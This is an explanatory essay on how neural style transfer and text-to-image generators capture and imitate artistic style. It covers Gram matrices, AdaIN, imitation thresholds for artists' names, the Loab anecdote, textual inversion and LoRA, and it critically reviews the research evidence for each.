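VGG-19 learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with almost no art in it. The essay *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?* raises the question of how the network can help imitate *The Starry Night* when it was never trained on that painting, and perhaps not on any painting. Part of the answer is that the program receives the painting as input, so the network only has to supply useful measurements. Filters that distinguish fur from bark or ripples from smooth water will also respond differently to different brushstrokes.

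Gatys and colleagues also conjectured that a network learns to represent content separately from appearance because it is trained to recognise objects. To recognise a dog in any light or setting, for example, it has to ignore every variation that doesn't change whether the animal is a dog.

Gatys and colleagues' own texture experiments complicate that suggestion by showing that a Gram matrix can retain information about an image's content as well as its style. They trained a simple classifier to name objects using only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer, slightly above the layers used for style. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. So a Gram matrix from a late layer retains nearly all the information the network uses to name the object. It discards the positions of features, but a muzzle, two ears and some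 fur are good evidence of a dog wherever they appear in the image.

It is also unclear how much the training on objects matters. When Gatys and colleagues gave the VGG network random weights, it failed to produce textures, and they concluded that learned filters were crucial. But *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports high-quality textures from a network with a single layer of random, untrained filters. Recording which features occur together evidently captures much of a texture, even when the features are rather arbitrary. This result applies only to textures, whereas style transfer also has to keep the photograph recognisable, and a network that can identify objects has a clearer advantage in that task.

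### Style as a distribution of features

Gatys and colleagues showed that matching Gram matrices works, but they did not explain why these matrices should capture a style. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation that treats each position in a layer as a separate sample. The four positions in the harbour example become the samples (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), where the first number is the thick-stroke activation and the second is the orange activation. In this view, two images have similar styles if their samples have similar distributions.

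Statisticians compare such clouds with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They convert each sample into a longer list $\phi$, average the lists within each cloud, and measure the distance between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \phi(f_k) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \phi(s_k) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $f_k$ and $s_k$ are the samples from the new picture and the painting. Suppose $\phi$ lists every product of two activations at a position, so the sample (2, 1) becomes (4, 2, 2, 1). Averaging these products over all positions gives the Gram matrix divided by $M$, so the style loss for a layer equals $\mathrm{MMD}^2/(4N^2)$. In the example with a loss of 0.25, each of the four averages differs by 1 between the two pictures, so the squared MMD is 4 and the loss is 4/16 = 0.25.

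The choice of $\phi$ determines which differences between the clouds count. If $\phi$ leaves each sample unchanged, the comparison covers only average activations. Li and colleagues tried this, a more sensitive comparison, and a version that matched each channel's mean and standard deviation. All three transferred style acceptably, judged by eye, but with different results. In the later layers, for example, matching averages produced thicker strokes than matching Gram matrices did. Li and colleagues concluded that the pairings between channels are not essential to style transfer.

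The Gram matrix cannot fully support their broader claim that the distribution of features represents the style. A channel with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (2, 0, 0, 0) both give 4 when paired with themselves, although the first feature is spread evenly over the image and the second is concentrated in one spot. *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), a review of the field, identifies this kind of ambiguity as the main reason the optimisation was unstable.

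### Two numbers per channel

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, reduced the specification to the mean and standard deviation of each channel and dispensed with the slow search for pixels. Their operation, known as AdaIN, adjusts the photograph's activations $x$ to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the painting's activations $y$, one channel at a time:

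$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

If a channel has activations (2, 4, 4, 2) for the photograph, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's mean for that channel is 10 and its standard deviation is 2, adjusting the photograph's activations to match gives (8, 12, 12, 8). The feature is now as strong on average as in the painting, but it is still strongest in the two middle positions, as in the photograph. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted activations into an image.

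Huang and Belongie's method, AdaIN, took about 0.03 seconds to process a 256-pixel image, compared with 14 seconds for the original method. They applied it at a single layer of VGG-19 with 512 channels, so the painting enters the process as 1,024 numbers. Producing a picture from those numbers also requires the decoder, which they trained on roughly 80,000 paintings and as many photographs. Some of what the original method had to specify for each painting may therefore be stored in the decoder's weights.

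The shorter list also omits how channels vary together. If the second channel in the harbour example changes from (0, 1, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 2, 1) while the first stays the same, neither channel's mean or standard deviation changes, so AdaIN would treat the two paintings as identical. But the Gram entry for the pair rises from 4 to 5, because orange now coincides more with the thick strokes. Huang and Belongie acknowledged that they matched only "the most basic feature statistics", and that their results were sometimes slightly worse than those of slower methods.

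Huang and Belongie also tested whether these statistics carry style. Earlier researchers had found that style transfer networks learn faster if they standardise each channel separately for every image, and had attributed this to the removal of differences in contrast. Huang and Belongie gave all the training images the same contrast, and the advantage remained. When they converted all the images to one style before training, the advantage became much smaller. This supports their view that standardising a channel removes style, but the test is partly circular because they converted the images with an existing style transfer network, which already relied on feature statistics to match styles.

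StyleGAN, NVIDIA's generator of realistic faces, applied the same operation, AdaIN, without using a painting. It is a generative adversarial network, which learns by competing with a second network that is trained to distinguish its images from real ones. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) describes how the program turns random numbers into a list of 512 values, then uses that list to compute a scale and a shift for every channel in each layer, which AdaIN applies. The generator starts from the same fixed block of numbers every time, so these scales and shifts determine the whole face, apart from the effect of some added noise.

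Karras and colleagues called the scales and shifts "styles" because similar networks already used them for style transfer, but they control much more than artistic style. When the researchers copied the values for the coarsest layers from one face to another, they also transferred the pose, face shape and glasses. Copying the values for the finest layers transferred mainly the colour scheme and small-scale texture. Whether a channel's mean and spread amount to style therefore depends on the network and the layer. *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports that a later version, StyleGAN2, redesigned the normalisation because it was causing blobs that looked like water droplets.

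### What the statistics leave out

A Gram matrix can preserve local arrangement, such as the way a mast meets its rigging, because each activation in a late layer depends on a sizeable patch of the image. It does not preserve the arrangement of the whole canvas. When Gatys and colleagues applied their texture method to an ordinary photograph, the result kept small local structures but scrambled the scene. The method also worked poorly on very regular structures such as brick walls, where each part has to line up with distant ones. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) was an early attempt to fix this. Some information about position does survive, because certain channels are active only along the edge of an image. Gatys and colleagues noticed this when a yellow box from the bottom left of a source image kept reappearing near the same corner of their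 textures.

The statistics therefore leave out most of a painting's composition. They can capture much of the difference between linear and painterly, one of Wölfflin's five pairs of terms, but very little of another pair, whether a composition rests within its frame or seems to run past it. They also leave out the choice of subject, because the user supplies it. If the thick-stroke painter always includes dockers but the user's photograph shows an empty quay, the output will show the quay in thick strokes, without dockers.

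Deliberate distortion is harder to imitate. Some painters lengthen necks, tilt tables towards the viewer or show a face from two sides at once, and these habits are as much a part of their style as their colours. But the content loss penalises any departure from the photograph's layout. Gatys and colleagues combined a photograph of houses with a cubist seated nude that Picasso painted in 1910. The resulting picture has the painting's colours and local structure, but the overall arrangement of the houses is the same as in the photograph. Reducing the weight on content doesn't help much, because the Gram matrices don't specify how to rebuild a house in a cubist style, and the house only dissolves into texture.

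Later methods address some of these gaps. Many use diffusion models and insert features from the style picture while the model removes noise. Panda and colleagues describe one approach that changes the model's attention layers so that each location in the new picture draws on the best-matching places in the style picture. The new sky can then take its style from the painted sky, whereas a Gram matrix averages over the entire canvas. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that such methods still copy the look of one or a few works instead of an artist's wider style. Their method learns from hundreds of works by the same artist and preserves the photograph's general structure while letting shapes deform in the artist's manner.

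### Gram matrices as a score

Researchers still often evaluate new techniques with the style loss from the earlier method, reporting how closely the Gram matrices of the output match those of the reference picture. Panda and colleagues included a VGG style loss of this kind among their measures in 2025. *Gram-MMD* (2026) proposes using Gram matrices to assess how realistic a set of images is.

A style-transfer score based on Gram matrices does not measure composition or deliberate distortion, so a method that learned to lengthen necks like Modigliani would score little better than one that copied only his colours and surfaces. The score also favours methods trained on the same or similar statistics. Because Gram matrices retain information about objects, a faithful imitation may score badly if it depicts a different subject. *MegaStyle* (2026) similarly argues that the features behind Gram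 loss and CLIP-based scores reflect what an image depicts more than its style.

In *StyleJudge*, Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the Gram score against human judgement. They collected ratings from 1 to 10 for pictures that a generator had converted to twelve styles, including watercolour, charcoal and mosaic. On 728 pairs of source and result, covering ten of the styles, the Gram score's correlation with the ratings was 0.041, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.168 for a score based on CLIP and 0.291 for the researchers' own trained evaluator.

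These figures call for caution because only one person rated each pair, and all three raters were project team members without formal art training. In a separate pilot, two raters' scores for 50 pairs had a correlation of only 0.25, which could be due to chance. The researchers also rounded the Gram scores to a ten-point scale, which may have erased real differences. Every picture came from one family of generators.

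Noisy ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because a much cruder measure did better on the same pairs. It measured only how far the result had moved from the source photograph, using no information about the target style, and gave a correlation of 0.405. Most of the test pictures were intermediate stages between a photograph and its finished stylisation, and the raters preferred stronger stylisation. The test therefore largely measured how well a score tracked the amount of style a picture had acquired, and the Gram score failed at that. This doesn't show that it would do equally badly on a collection of finished pictures.

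Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*. They used twelve methods, including the original technique of Gatys and colleagues, AdaIN and ChatGPT, to combine six photographs with twelve artworks, producing 864 pictures. The 264 participants cast 34,608 votes, choosing between pairs of pictures for style, content and overall success. An evaluator trained on these votes agreed with people substantially better than Gram loss did on examples left out of its training. The researchers add that existing scores are unreliable where a style abstracts or restructures the forms it depicts.

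People do not agree perfectly about style either. Deng and colleagues had other participants repeat some of the comparisons and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two pictures imitated the same artwork, agreement on which better captured its style was 0.547, compared with 0.663 for content. When the pictures imitated different artworks, agreement on style fell to 0.389. An evaluator trained on such votes learns the majority opinion, and the majority is least clear in comparisons across styles, where a common score would be most useful.

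## How an artist's name comes to call up a style

Style transfer starts from a painting, but someone who types "a harbour in the style of Georges Seurat" identifies the style only by the artist's name. The image generator has learned from captioned pictures to associate that name with a look.

### From caption to pointer

Suppose the harbour painter with the thick strokes is Hanne Krog, and several hundred captions in the training data resemble "Hanne Krog, Fishing Boats, oil on canvas". Predicting ragged dabs when her name appears lowers the model's loss, so training gradually links the name to the dabs. No caption has to include a phrase like "thick strokes", and consistently using the label "Painter 4471" instead of her name could have created the same link.

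The text encoder learns part of the link between a name and a style before the generator is trained. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions, so CLIP's embedding of a painter's name already reflects which pictures tend to appear with it. The generator then learns to turn that embedding into pixels.

A generator can learn an artist's style from captions that use a different version of the name than the prompt does. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found only 19 training images for the name "Gustav Adolf Mossa", yet Stable Diffusion imitated him unexpectedly well. Another 15,850 images were listed under just "Mossa". The same thing happened with the face of the actress Thandiwe Newton, who had 172 images under that spelling and 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". The text encoder gives the two spellings nearly identical embeddings,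 so a prompt with one can call up what the generator learned from the other.

An artist's name should also stop working as a prompt if the artist's pictures are removed from the training data. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski but version 2.1 could not, and they later read a press report that his work had been excluded from the training data for 2.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that exclusion, because version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, which may have had no useful embedding for his name. On either explanation, the name failed because it was no longer linked to the pictures. A prompt that described his style in ordinary words would not have depended on that link.

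### Scoring a style with a style descriptor

Studying these links on a large scale requires a program that scores how closely a picture matches an artist's style. Gram matrices do this poorly. In the WikiArt test, they found a picture by the same artist only 25.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the larger CLIP model. Somepalli and colleagues therefore built a style descriptor, an embedding that places images in the same style close together.

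"Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models" builds a dataset from 12 million captioned images in LAION, the public collection that also supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. The researchers searched the captions for about 5,600 names of artists, movements and mediums, then dropped phrases too common to indicate a style, such as "photograph". After removing dead links and near-duplicates, they had 511,921 images with 3,840 different tags.

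Training then pulls together the embeddings of images that share a tag. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, $s$, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In its standard form, the loss for two images $i$ and $j$ with a tag in common is

$$L_{ij} = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The sum covers all the other images in the batch, and $\tau$, which Somepalli and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. Suppose a Krog picture of a harbour has a similarity of 0.4 to a Krog picture of an orchard, and similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to two pictures by other people. The fraction is then 54.6/(54.6 + 20.1 + 7.4), or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the similarity between the two Krog pictures to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.01.

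A second part of the training treats two altered copies of the same image as a match. The alterations include flips, rotations and resizing, but not blurring or colour changes, because the descriptor has to remain sensitive to those.

With the finished descriptor, the nearest neighbour of a WikiArt picture was by the same artist 64.6% of the time. Many of its mistakes are understandable, such as confusing Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who painted similar landscapes, and Picasso with Georges Braque. In a small survey, 30 untrained people tried to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given picture. They did worse than the descriptor and most of the other networks.

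The descriptor has a weakness as a test of generators, because both learned from the names in captions in the same collection of images. If Krog's name appears with fog and masts as well as thick strokes, both networks can learn to associate her name with fog, and the descriptor may rate a picture as closer to her style just because it is foggy.

Somepalli and colleagues looked for this problem by specifying the subject in the prompt. When the prompt was just "A painting in the style of" plus an artist's name, the real picture closest to Stable Diffusion 2.1's output carried that artist's tag 24.5% of the time. The rate fell to 10.8% when the prompt asked for a woman, 6.4% for a house and 4.9% for a dog. The generator may imitate artists less well when the prompt asks for a subject they rarely painted, or the descriptor may depend too much on subject. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation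 is right, and both also fit the finding that the rate for dog prompts tended to fall less for artists who painted varied subjects.

### How many pictures a name needs

Verma and colleagues define the imitation threshold as the number of training images a generator needs before it can imitate something. Measuring it directly for Krog would mean training many copies of a generator on data that differ only in how many of her pictures they include. They estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single artist or person with 100,000 images. They instead compared different artists within existing generators, using an artist with 50 training images to estimate how well a generator would imitate a more famous artist if it had trained on only 50 of that artist's images.

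Their procedure for art had five steps:

1. They assembled two sets of 400 art styles, one classical and one modern, with very different numbers of training images.
2. They searched the training captions for each name and used the descriptor built by Somepalli and colleagues to discard images that did not resemble the artist's known works. Across art and faces, only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name actually showed the artist's work or the person.
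3. They generated 1,000 images per name, using five prompts such as "A sketch in the style of X".
4. They averaged the cosine similarities between the generated images and the training images.
5. They sorted the artists by number of training images and applied a statistical algorithm to find the first point at which the average score jumped.

For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at 112 images for classical styles and 198 for modern ones. For version 2.1, it came at 185 and 241. The study's summary gives a range of 200 to 600, but this also covers faces, which had thresholds of 234 to 527. Versions 1.1 and 1.5 learned from 2.3 billion images, so 112 is only about one in 20 million. Van Gogh, by comparison, had roughly 213,000 images.

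An art expert rated generated images for 20 styles, half from each side of the threshold, and agreed with the threshold on 19 of them. This is reassuring, but it is one person's opinion on a small number of styles.

The threshold describes a group of artists, and any one artist may need far more or fewer images. A generator could presumably learn the blue-stripe painter's style from fewer pictures than it needs for a painter who changed style every decade. Verma and colleagues assume that artists in a set are interchangeable in this respect. To check, they compared artists whose image counts differed by less than ten and found that the average difference in score was close to zero. But they averaged positive and negative differences together, so large gaps in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

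They also assume that every image contributes equally, but some of their own results count against this. The television personality Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them, and the generator imitated her face badly. An artist whose name mostly accompanies photographs of crowded exhibitions could have the same problem. Famous artists may also have sharper reproductions and more accurate captions, which would help a generator regardless of the number of images.

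Verma and colleagues published the study under a new title, *How Many Images Does It Take?*, in December 2025, but all of these generators date from 2022. The researchers chose them because their training data was public, and don't claim that the thresholds apply to other models. The thresholds also concern only what a generator learns in its main training. Someone who trains it further on one artist's work can get an imitation from far fewer pictures.

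### How many artists an early generator could imitate

Even when similarity jumps, a viewer may not be able to tell whose style the generator imitated. Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They considered an artist's style distinctive if a program could consistently pick out the artist's works from those of hundreds of others, and they considered the style reproduced if the program attributed the generated pictures to the same artist.

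ArtSavant, a tool built by Moayeri and colleagues, compares 372 artists who each have at least 100 works on WikiArt. Its main component is a small classifier that predicts a picture's artist from its CLIP embedding. The classifier correctly identified the artist of 72.8% of the real pictures held out of its training. For 89.3% of the artists, it labelled at least half of their held-out pictures correctly. Most of the remaining artists' work resembled that of someone else in the collection. For example, the classifier had trouble separating Jamie Wyeth's work from that of his father, Andrew.

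The researchers then gave three generators the titles of real paintings along with the artists' names. For 20.2% of the 372 artists, at least half of the generated pictures, on average, passed as that artist's work. Moayeri and colleagues describe these artists as at risk of having their styles copied. That share averaged above 75% for only 16 artists, including Van Gogh, Monet, Renoir and the living Polish painter Jacek Yerka. It was below 5% for about a quarter of the artists.

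The figures also come from generators released in 2022 (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney), and a newer one might do much better. When Moayeri and colleagues checked some results by eye, they found that some failed matches missed the style altogether, while others looked like the intended artist's work but just as much like a similar artist's. An early generator asked to imitate a minor impressionist could therefore produce a passable impressionist landscape with nothing specific to that painter.

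The test could also overstate how well the generator imitates a style. A prompt that includes a painting's title supplies a subject as well as a name, and the classifier may recognise the subject instead of the style. The classifier also only distinguishes each artist from the other 371 in the collection, so if Krog were the only one who painted harbours in thick strokes, it might attribute any harbour painted that way to her.

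ArtSavant's second component attributes pictures to artists using only readable words. It uses CLIP to assign tags from a list of 260, covering things like colours, shapes and brushwork, and looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work but in few others'. No single tag identified an artist, but combinations often did. This component ranked the right artist first for 61.6% of the real artists, compared with 89.3% for the classifier. Part of the gap is due to CLIP applying tags wrongly rather than to a lack of words. When three raters checked a tag on each of 1,000 pictures, a majority rejected it 17% of the time, and all three agreed only 51% of the time.

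### Subjects that come with the name

Training ties an artist's name to whole pictures, so a prompt that includes the name can produce the artist's favourite subjects as well as the style. Somepalli and colleagues noticed this when they put two artists' names in one prompt. Most of the results showed women, though they had not asked for any, because the artists they had chosen often painted women.

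Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, traced which parts of a picture are associated with which words. They made a heatmap for each word by adding up how strongly the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion XL, a model from 2023, matched the word with each location in the image. In a picture of a giraffe in the style of analytical cubism, for example, the heatmap for "giraffe" covers mainly the animal, and the heatmap for the style covers mainly the rest of the picture.

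To measure the overlap, Ferrara and colleagues kept only the strongest parts of two heatmaps and divided the area they share by the total area they cover. If the content word covers 40 squares of a grid, the style covers 50 and they share 10, the overlap is 10/80, or 0.125. They then subtracted the overlap between content and style from the average overlap between either term and the other words in the prompt, such as "painting". A positive result means that content and style overlap less with each other than they do, on average, with the other words.

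One study combined 80 everyday subjects with 50 artists and movements in four phrasings, giving 16,000 prompts. On average, the words for style and content overlapped less than other pairs of words. The difference was 0.43 for giraffes but 0.03 for people. Among artists, it ranged from 0.35 for Dürer to −0.07 for Rembrandt, the only one with a negative average.

In one exception, a prompt for a cow in Rembrandt's style produced a cow wearing clothes, and the heatmap for the style highlighted the clothes. In another, a prompt for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, produced an image that also included a woman. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that the generator may treat a subject as part of a style when the two appear together often enough.

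The heatmaps are weaker evidence for the broader claim that the generator separates style from content. An artist's brushwork should appear on the giraffe as well as behind it, so a style that covered the whole image would overlap heavily with the subject. Little overlap could mean that the style word mainly affects the background. It could also mean that the heatmap misses some of the style word's influence. The text encoder lets words in a prompt affect one another's embeddings, so part of the effect of "cubism" may reach the giraffe through the word "giraffe".

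### Twelve artists grade imitations of their own work

Artists may be the best judges of imitations of their own work. In *The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Bucharest asked twelve contemporary artists from five countries for three works each, including paintings, drawings, sculptures and installations. For each work, they had ChatGPT generate two pastiches, meaning new works in the manner of the original. The prompt asked for the artist's spirit, technique and style, but a different composition and concept. It didn't name the artist, so the uploaded image indicated which style to imitate.

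The artists graded how far they recognised their own artistic language, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The average grade was 3.58, compared with 4.83 for aesthetic or artistic value.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro image model, also known as Nano Banana, in *Back to Back with a Copy* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026). The average grade for recognition rose to 4.99, while the grade for value fell to 4.26. In both studies, they also compared originals and pastiches using five computer-vision models. The distances are 1 minus the cosine similarity, so lower means closer:

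| Measure | What the researchers take it to capture | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN statistics | texture and colour | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| CLIP | meaning and concept | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| ResNet-50 | artistic style | 0.454 | 0.441 |
| DINOv2 | fine detail and composition | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| VGG-19 | overall perceptual features | 0.674 | 0.699 |

By these measures, Gemini's pastiches were 15% closer to the originals in meaning but slightly further away in texture, colour and perceptual features. Its two pastiches of the same work differed more from each other, by about 10% on average. Apart from the difference in meaning, the differences are small, and the researchers do not report whether they are larger than chance would produce.

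Dinu and colleagues conclude that both generators match texture well but fail at composition, which they call the compositional gap. The distances do not establish such a gap. Each model has its own scale, so 0.063 on one and 0.674 on another cannot be compared directly. The AdaIN figures consist of averages and spreads that are never negative, which tends to make any two pictures score as similar. Neither study gives the distance between two works by the same artist, or between works by two unrelated artists, which would be a useful comparison. The prompt also asked for a different composition, so a large distance in composition may show that the generator followed instructions.

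The labels in the second column also need some caution. *fruit-SALAD* (Ohm, Karjus and colleagues, 2024) used a generator to make 10,000 pictures of ten fruits in ten styles, and found that vision models differ widely in how much weight they give to the fruit and the style. Most such measures mix the two. In the first pastiche study, Dinu and colleagues thought the VGG-19 distance matched human judgement, because a grade of 3.58 out of 10 converts to a distance of 0.642, close to the measured 0.648. In the second study, the artists' grade rose to 4.99, which converts to 0.501, but the VGG-19 distance increased instead of falling, which undermines that conclusion.

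The artists' comments are more informative than the distances. Tom Chamberlain builds up his drawings by making, erasing and redrawing marks until the surface looks almost weightless. ChatGPT's version lacked this depth, and he said the images made him "want more hand, more touch". Ion Grigorescu deliberately left his painting *Măriuca* looking unfinished. ChatGPT finished it, and he thought only the bed cover had the right spirit. He compared the results to the Munich Academy of 1900. Oana Năstăsache objected to Gemini's colours, particularly a combination of ochre and green that she found "cold and muddy" and would never use.

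Both generators also failed to reproduce the irony of Ciprian Mureșan's *Pioneers*, which depicts communist youth as rebels and villains to mock Romanian propaganda of the 1980s. Each produced ordinary patriotic drummers. Someone who doesn't know the history may not see the irony in a single picture, and the generators received only the picture and a general instruction.

Some of the comments also complicate the finding that Gemini was the better imitator. Grigorescu said its pastiches followed his concept and composition but failed in spirit, technique and style, which is nearly the opposite of the prompt's instructions. Philip Patkowitsch thought Gemini's pastiches presented his works better, but only because they reused parts of the original image. If other artists recognised their work in Gemini's pictures for the same reason, its higher grade partly reflects copied content.

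The grades have other limits. The artists knew which generator had made each picture, and they saw ChatGPT's before Gemini's. Most of the artists belong to the same gallery, and photographs of sculptures and installations give a generator little information about their depth. The results are therefore better evidence of how these twelve people felt about imitations of their work than of whether other viewers would have been fooled.

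Gemini also tended to drift towards famous art. Some of its pastiches resembled Egon Schiele's work or Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, and Grigorescu called one result "closer to forgery than to pastiche", meaning a forgery of Schiele. The studies do not explain the drift, but it would be expected if the generator was trained on a few works by a living Romanian painter and thousands of reproductions of Schiele. A single uploaded picture would then be weak evidence about an unfamiliar style, and the generator would default to a similar style that it had learned from many more examples.

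## Calling up a style that has no name

An artist's name works as a prompt only if captions in the training data linked it to a look. A generator may have learned the band of lilac that the six port painters put under the horizon, but no caption contains a word for what the six have in common, so no prompt can call it up by name.

### A look nobody can ask for

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern described this problem in 2022 in *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?*. Users can't request a nameless style by name. They also have trouble discussing it, because people start discussing a new style by naming it. If the style turns up by chance, they probably won't recognise it as a style. Gwern imagines a user in a world without Impressionism who happens to generate *The Starry Night*, finds the blobby effect odd and generates something else.

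A user who did like the picture still couldn't reuse its style. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's generator at the time, could produce variations of an image, but these mixed its subject, style and details together. Gwern thought the interface was the limitation. The generator's internal representations might well have room for styles nobody had yet made, close to well-known ones, but users could reach them only by typing text or asking for variations.

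A prompt such as "a harbour with a band of lilac under the horizon" might be enough to imitate the six port painters. Gwern's argument therefore applies fully only when the words available to describe a style also fit many other styles.

His example of a possible nameless style is "Loab". Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022) recounts how the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, found Loab through negative prompts, which ask for the opposite of some text. Swanson asked for the opposite of "Brando" and got a logo with the lettering "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then asked for the opposite of that logo, wondering if it would be Marlon Brando, and got several pictures of the same sad-looking older woman with red cheeks.

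In a diffusion model, a negative prompt usually works by reversing a calculation called guidance. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

A positive weight $w$ pushes the image towards the prompt, and a negative weight pushes it away. If the prompt raises the prediction for one pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, a weight of −1 gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With a negative weight, the prompt determines only what the image moves away from, so the result can be an image that no caption describes.

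When Swanson combined the woman's picture with other images, such as a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, the results were often extremely gory. Swanson reported that the woman kept reappearing after several rounds of combining outputs with new images, even when she had disappeared in between.

This evidence is anecdotal. Swanson had at least a thousand such images, chose which ones to post, and withheld the name of the generator to avoid starting a trend for gore. Gwern attributed Loab to Stable Diffusion, but Swanson dated the discovery to April 2022, months before Stable Diffusion's public release. According to The Premier Daily, Swanson told CNET that the thread described the process accurately but embellished the creepiness, and that changes to the software had made the exact technique impossible. Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?* mentions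 another claimed discovery from the same year, a "hidden language" in DALL-E, which others mostly failed to replicate.

Even if the account is accurate, Loab is an imperfect example of a style. A face and gore are things an image depicts, so she is at least as much a recurring subject as a style. She also now has a name, and Gwern pointed out that later generators might learn it from the images and discussion online. Until then, anyone who wanted more images of her had to supply one as input.

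### Fitting a new word to a few pictures

A more systematic solution is to invent a word and find an embedding for it. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) called this textual inversion in *An Image is Worth One Word*. A text encoder first looks up each word, or fragment of a word, in a table of embeddings. Gal and colleagues added an entry for an invented word, $S_*$, and adjusted only that entry to fit example images. The invented word is called a learned token.

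For the six port painters, the procedure would be:

1. The user collects three to five of their pictures, preferably of different subjects.
2. The program gives $S_*$ the embedding of a rough existing word, such as "painting".
3. It adds noise to one of the pictures and pairs it with a neutral caption, such as "A painting in the style of $S_*$".
4. The generator predicts the noise. The program then adjusts the new embedding slightly to lower the error.
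5. The program repeats the last two steps, 5,000 times in the experiments by Gal and colleagues.

The objective is the same as in the generator's original training, except that the only thing free to change is the new embedding $v$:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\, \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the encoded caption when $S_*$ has embedding $v$, and "arg min" means the value of $v$ that makes the average error smallest. Gal and colleagues froze all of the roughly 1.4 billion weights in the model they used. They stored only the embedding, which has 1,280 numbers in that model and would have 768 in the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

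A user can then type the new word in a sentence, such as "a lighthouse in the style of $S_*$", or combine two learned words, one for a subject and one for a style. Textual inversion doesn't change the generator's weights, so the generator must already have been able to produce whatever the new word calls up. When the method works for a style with no name, it supports Gwern's suspicion that generators can produce looks their users have no way to request.

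Gal and colleagues also compared learned tokens with written descriptions. They showed annotators four images of an object and asked for a caption that would let an artist recreate it. For each object, they collected five captions of up to 12 words and five of up to 30. Pictures generated from these captions usually had the object's most prominent features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. Pictures generated with the learned tokens reproduced more of this detail.

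This comparison concerns objects, and Gal and colleagues judged it by looking at examples. It also doesn't show that the captions were inadequate, since the generator may have failed to use details that a human artist would have used. The learned token had an advantage because the program had tuned it to this generator.

The examples can also leave it unclear which of their shared features belong to the style. If all five pictures show harbours, an embedding that produces masts as well as the lilac band will lower the error. The embedding is useful only with the text encoder and generator it was fitted to, so a user who switches models has to start again.

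### Changing the weights or supplying the picture

If a generator cannot already produce a style well, a new word may not be enough. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the generator's weights instead. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2021. Much of a network's work consists of multiplying activations by large tables of weights. LoRA leaves each original table $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

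$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ is a column containing 1 and 2, and $A$ is a row containing 3, 0 and 1, their product is a table with rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). The second row is twice the first because every row of the product is a multiple of one pattern, $A$. The number of columns in $B$ is the rank, which limits how many independent patterns the change can contain. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights has 1,048,576 entries, but a change of rank 4 takes only 2 × 4 × 1,024 = 8,192 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

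Training uses the example pictures and the usual noise-prediction loss but adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Users can save $A$ and $B$ as a separate file and switch it on when they want the style. The method can change how the generator draws, whereas textual inversion can change only the prompt. But with few examples, the weights can easily pick up the pictures' subjects as well as their style.

Users can also skip the fitting and supply a picture with each request. IP-Adapter, which Hu Ye and colleagues released in 2023, is a widely used tool for this. It passes the picture through CLIP's image network, and a small trained network converts the result into a few extra embeddings in the same format as those for words. Each cross-attention layer in the generator computes attention separately for the words and the picture, multiplies the picture's result by a weight, and adds the two together.

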